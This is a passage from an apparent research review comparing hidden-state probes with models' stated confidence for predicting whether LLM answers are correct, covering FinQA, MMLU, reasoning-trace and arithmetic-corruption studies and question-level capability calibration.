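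Surface features of the text explain part of the result. In a pilot with 800 questions, Wang trained a probe on a copy of Qwen with random weights, and it reached an AUROC of 0.625 over all answers even though that copy had no training in finance or arithmetic. Probes trained on FinQA and tested on TAT-QA, or the reverse, lost 0.07 to 0.16 AUROC and usually did worse than the model's output measures. Within TAT-QA, the probes' lead among confident answers was 0.06 to 0.12, but only 44 to 74 of those answers were wrong, and two of the three intervals for the lead included zero.

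The probe helped most with calculation errors, where a model had found the right figures but calculated the wrong result, and with answers that had the wrong sign. Its AUROC on calculation errors was 0.70 to 0.74, against 0.50 to 0.56 for the combined output measures, and its advantage on wrong signs was similar. The probe might be detecting faulty arithmetic in these cases, or it might have learned which questions require calculations that often go wrong.

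Xi and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment gives a less favourable picture. They asked Qwen each MMLU question with the options in four different orders and grouped the questions by the model's most common answer in each order:

| Qwen's most common answers | Share correct | Probe's average | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right in every order | 99% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Different in different orders | 42% | 0.57 | 0.85 |
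| The same wrong answer in every order | 4% | 0.67 | 0.89 |

Xi and colleagues conclude that the probe doesn't detect confident misconceptions, and 0.67 is far too high a probability for answers that are right 4% of the time. But the probe's confidence was on average 0.24 lower for consistent wrong answers than for consistent right ones, while stated confidence differed by only 0.05. This fits Wang's result, in which a probe ranked consistent answers moderately well. Again, the groups contain different questions, so difficulty may explain the gap.

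### Errors during the reasoning

A model may try several answers, some right and some wrong, before settling on one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes at these intermediate answers. They split each solution where words such as "wait" suggested a new line of reasoning, used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract and grade the answer in each part, and recorded the last layer's hidden state at the end of the part.

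For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.84 on three mathematics datasets and 0.67 on logic puzzles. For a larger model, it exceeded 0.9 on AIME competition problems. Across six models and four datasets, ECE ranged from 0.01 to 0.14.

These probes read the model at a point where it has something specific to evaluate, so Bulut's results from the first few hundred tokens don't directly apply. But Zhang and colleagues' main scores pool answers from different problems, with no question-only baseline. Bulut predicts that adding this baseline and a within-problem test would substantially reduce the reported advantage. A within-problem test would also need to account for each answer's position in the reasoning. If models tend to correct themselves, later answers will more often be right, and a probe could score well by detecting how far the reasoning has progressed.

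Zhang and colleagues found that hidden states also predicted the next intermediate answer before the model had written it, and did so more accurately closer to the answer. Accuracy peaked at 79%. It was about 14 points lower a tenth of the way through a part of the reasoning, 10 points lower halfway through and 5 points lower near the end. The problem doesn't change, so the improvement suggests that the probe picks up something from the reasoning, though this could still be a clearer sign of how hard the problem is for the model.

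Zhang and colleagues saved up to 24% of the tokens without losing accuracy by stopping the reasoning once the probe's confidence passed a threshold. This doesn't prove that the probe can distinguish right from wrong intermediate answers to the same problem, because a difficulty score could also save tokens by stopping at the first answer on easy problems and letting the model continue on hard ones.

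*The Knowing-Saying Gap* controls the problem more tightly by using 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, each with a correct version and one or more versions that have a wrong result inserted at an earlier step. In four models, one of them tested with and without extended reasoning, a linear probe separated correct from corrupted versions with AUROCs of at least 0.98. The probe still detected a type of error left out of its training, with an AUROC above 0.91.

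Difficulty can't explain this result, because both versions contain the same problem. But the wrong number is in the text the model reads, so the probe detects an error in the input, not a mistake the model made.

The same probe scored only 0.47 to 0.53 at predicting whether the inserted error would cause a wrong final answer. It had learned to detect corruption, and every case in this test was corrupted, so a near-chance result is unsurprising. A probe trained on final correctness might have done better. The models also solved only 23 to 31% of the correct versions, which left few cases where an inserted error could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

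Stated confidence did no better at predicting failure. Almost all the ratings were at the two ends of the scale, and answers at both ends were wrong about equally often. The study therefore shows that a model's hidden states can contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect, but the information found here wasn't whether the final answer is correct.

The designs control for different things:

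| Study | What stays the same | What can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut, within-problem test | The problem | The first 4 to 512 tokens of the attempt |
| Xi and colleagues, within-question test | The question | The reasoning and the answer |
| Wang, confident answers | Agreement among all eight samples | The question, including its difficulty and type |
| Zhang and colleagues, pooled scores | The model and dataset | The problem and the position in the reasoning |
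| *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, detecting errors | The base problem | The wrong number in the text |
| *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, predicting failure | The presence of an inserted error | The problem and the type of error |

### When accuracy on the question is the right target

A defender of probes can accept these results but argue that many uses require an estimate for the question, not for one answer. Yang and colleagues distinguish response calibration, in which confidence matches the grade of one answer, from capability calibration, in which it matches μ, the model's expected accuracy on the question. A score that depends only on the question can achieve perfect capability calibration even though its within-question AUROC is 0.5.

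The difference matters when a system can try more than once. The chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − μ)ᵏ. If μ is 0.2, at least one of sixteen attempts is right 97% of the time. But a single attempt is wrong 80% of the time, and anyone who treated that wrong answer as a measure of the model's ability would expect all sixteen to fail.

Yang and colleagues measured this effect on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B. The mean squared error of predictions based on the known grade of one answer rose from 0.054 for one attempt to 0.154 for 64 attempts. The error of a probe trained to predict μ from the question fell from 0.047 to 0.013.

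They also tested how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many questions. If a question has already been assigned j attempts, assigning one more raises the expected number of solved questions by μ(1 − μ)ʲ, so the system should assign the next attempt to the question where this value is highest. Doing this with the probe's estimates of μ solved more questions than giving every question the same number of attempts. For gpt-oss-20b on MATH-500, the model's stated confidence worked about as well as the probe and didn't require access to hidden states.

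Question-level accuracy is also the natural target for a system that decides before answering whether to decline a question or pass it to a person or another model, because there is no answer to judge yet. General difficulty may be enough for deciding when to call on a person, but choosing between two models of similar strength requires information specific to each model. That choice depends on the difference between their success rates, and difficulty that affects both equally doesn't help predict it.

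Once a user has an answer, the target is whether that answer is right. An estimate based only on the question can still account for much of the variation in correctness. On TriviaQA, Qwen gave both right and wrong answers to only 266 of 1,000 questions. The variance of the grades within each of these questions is at most 0.25, and it is zero for the others, so the average over all questions is at most 0.067. The total variance was about 0.197, so at least about two thirds of it was between questions.

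How much a probe gains from access to the answer depends on the task. Wang simulated a review of Qwen3-8B's FinQA answers in which reviewers checked the 20% that each method rated least reliable. The probe with access to the answer caught 45% of all errors, compared with 38% for the probe applied before the answer and 37% for P(True). For errors that the model repeated in all eight samples, the figures were 40%, 38% and 23%, so access to the answer added little to what the hidden state already revealed about the question.
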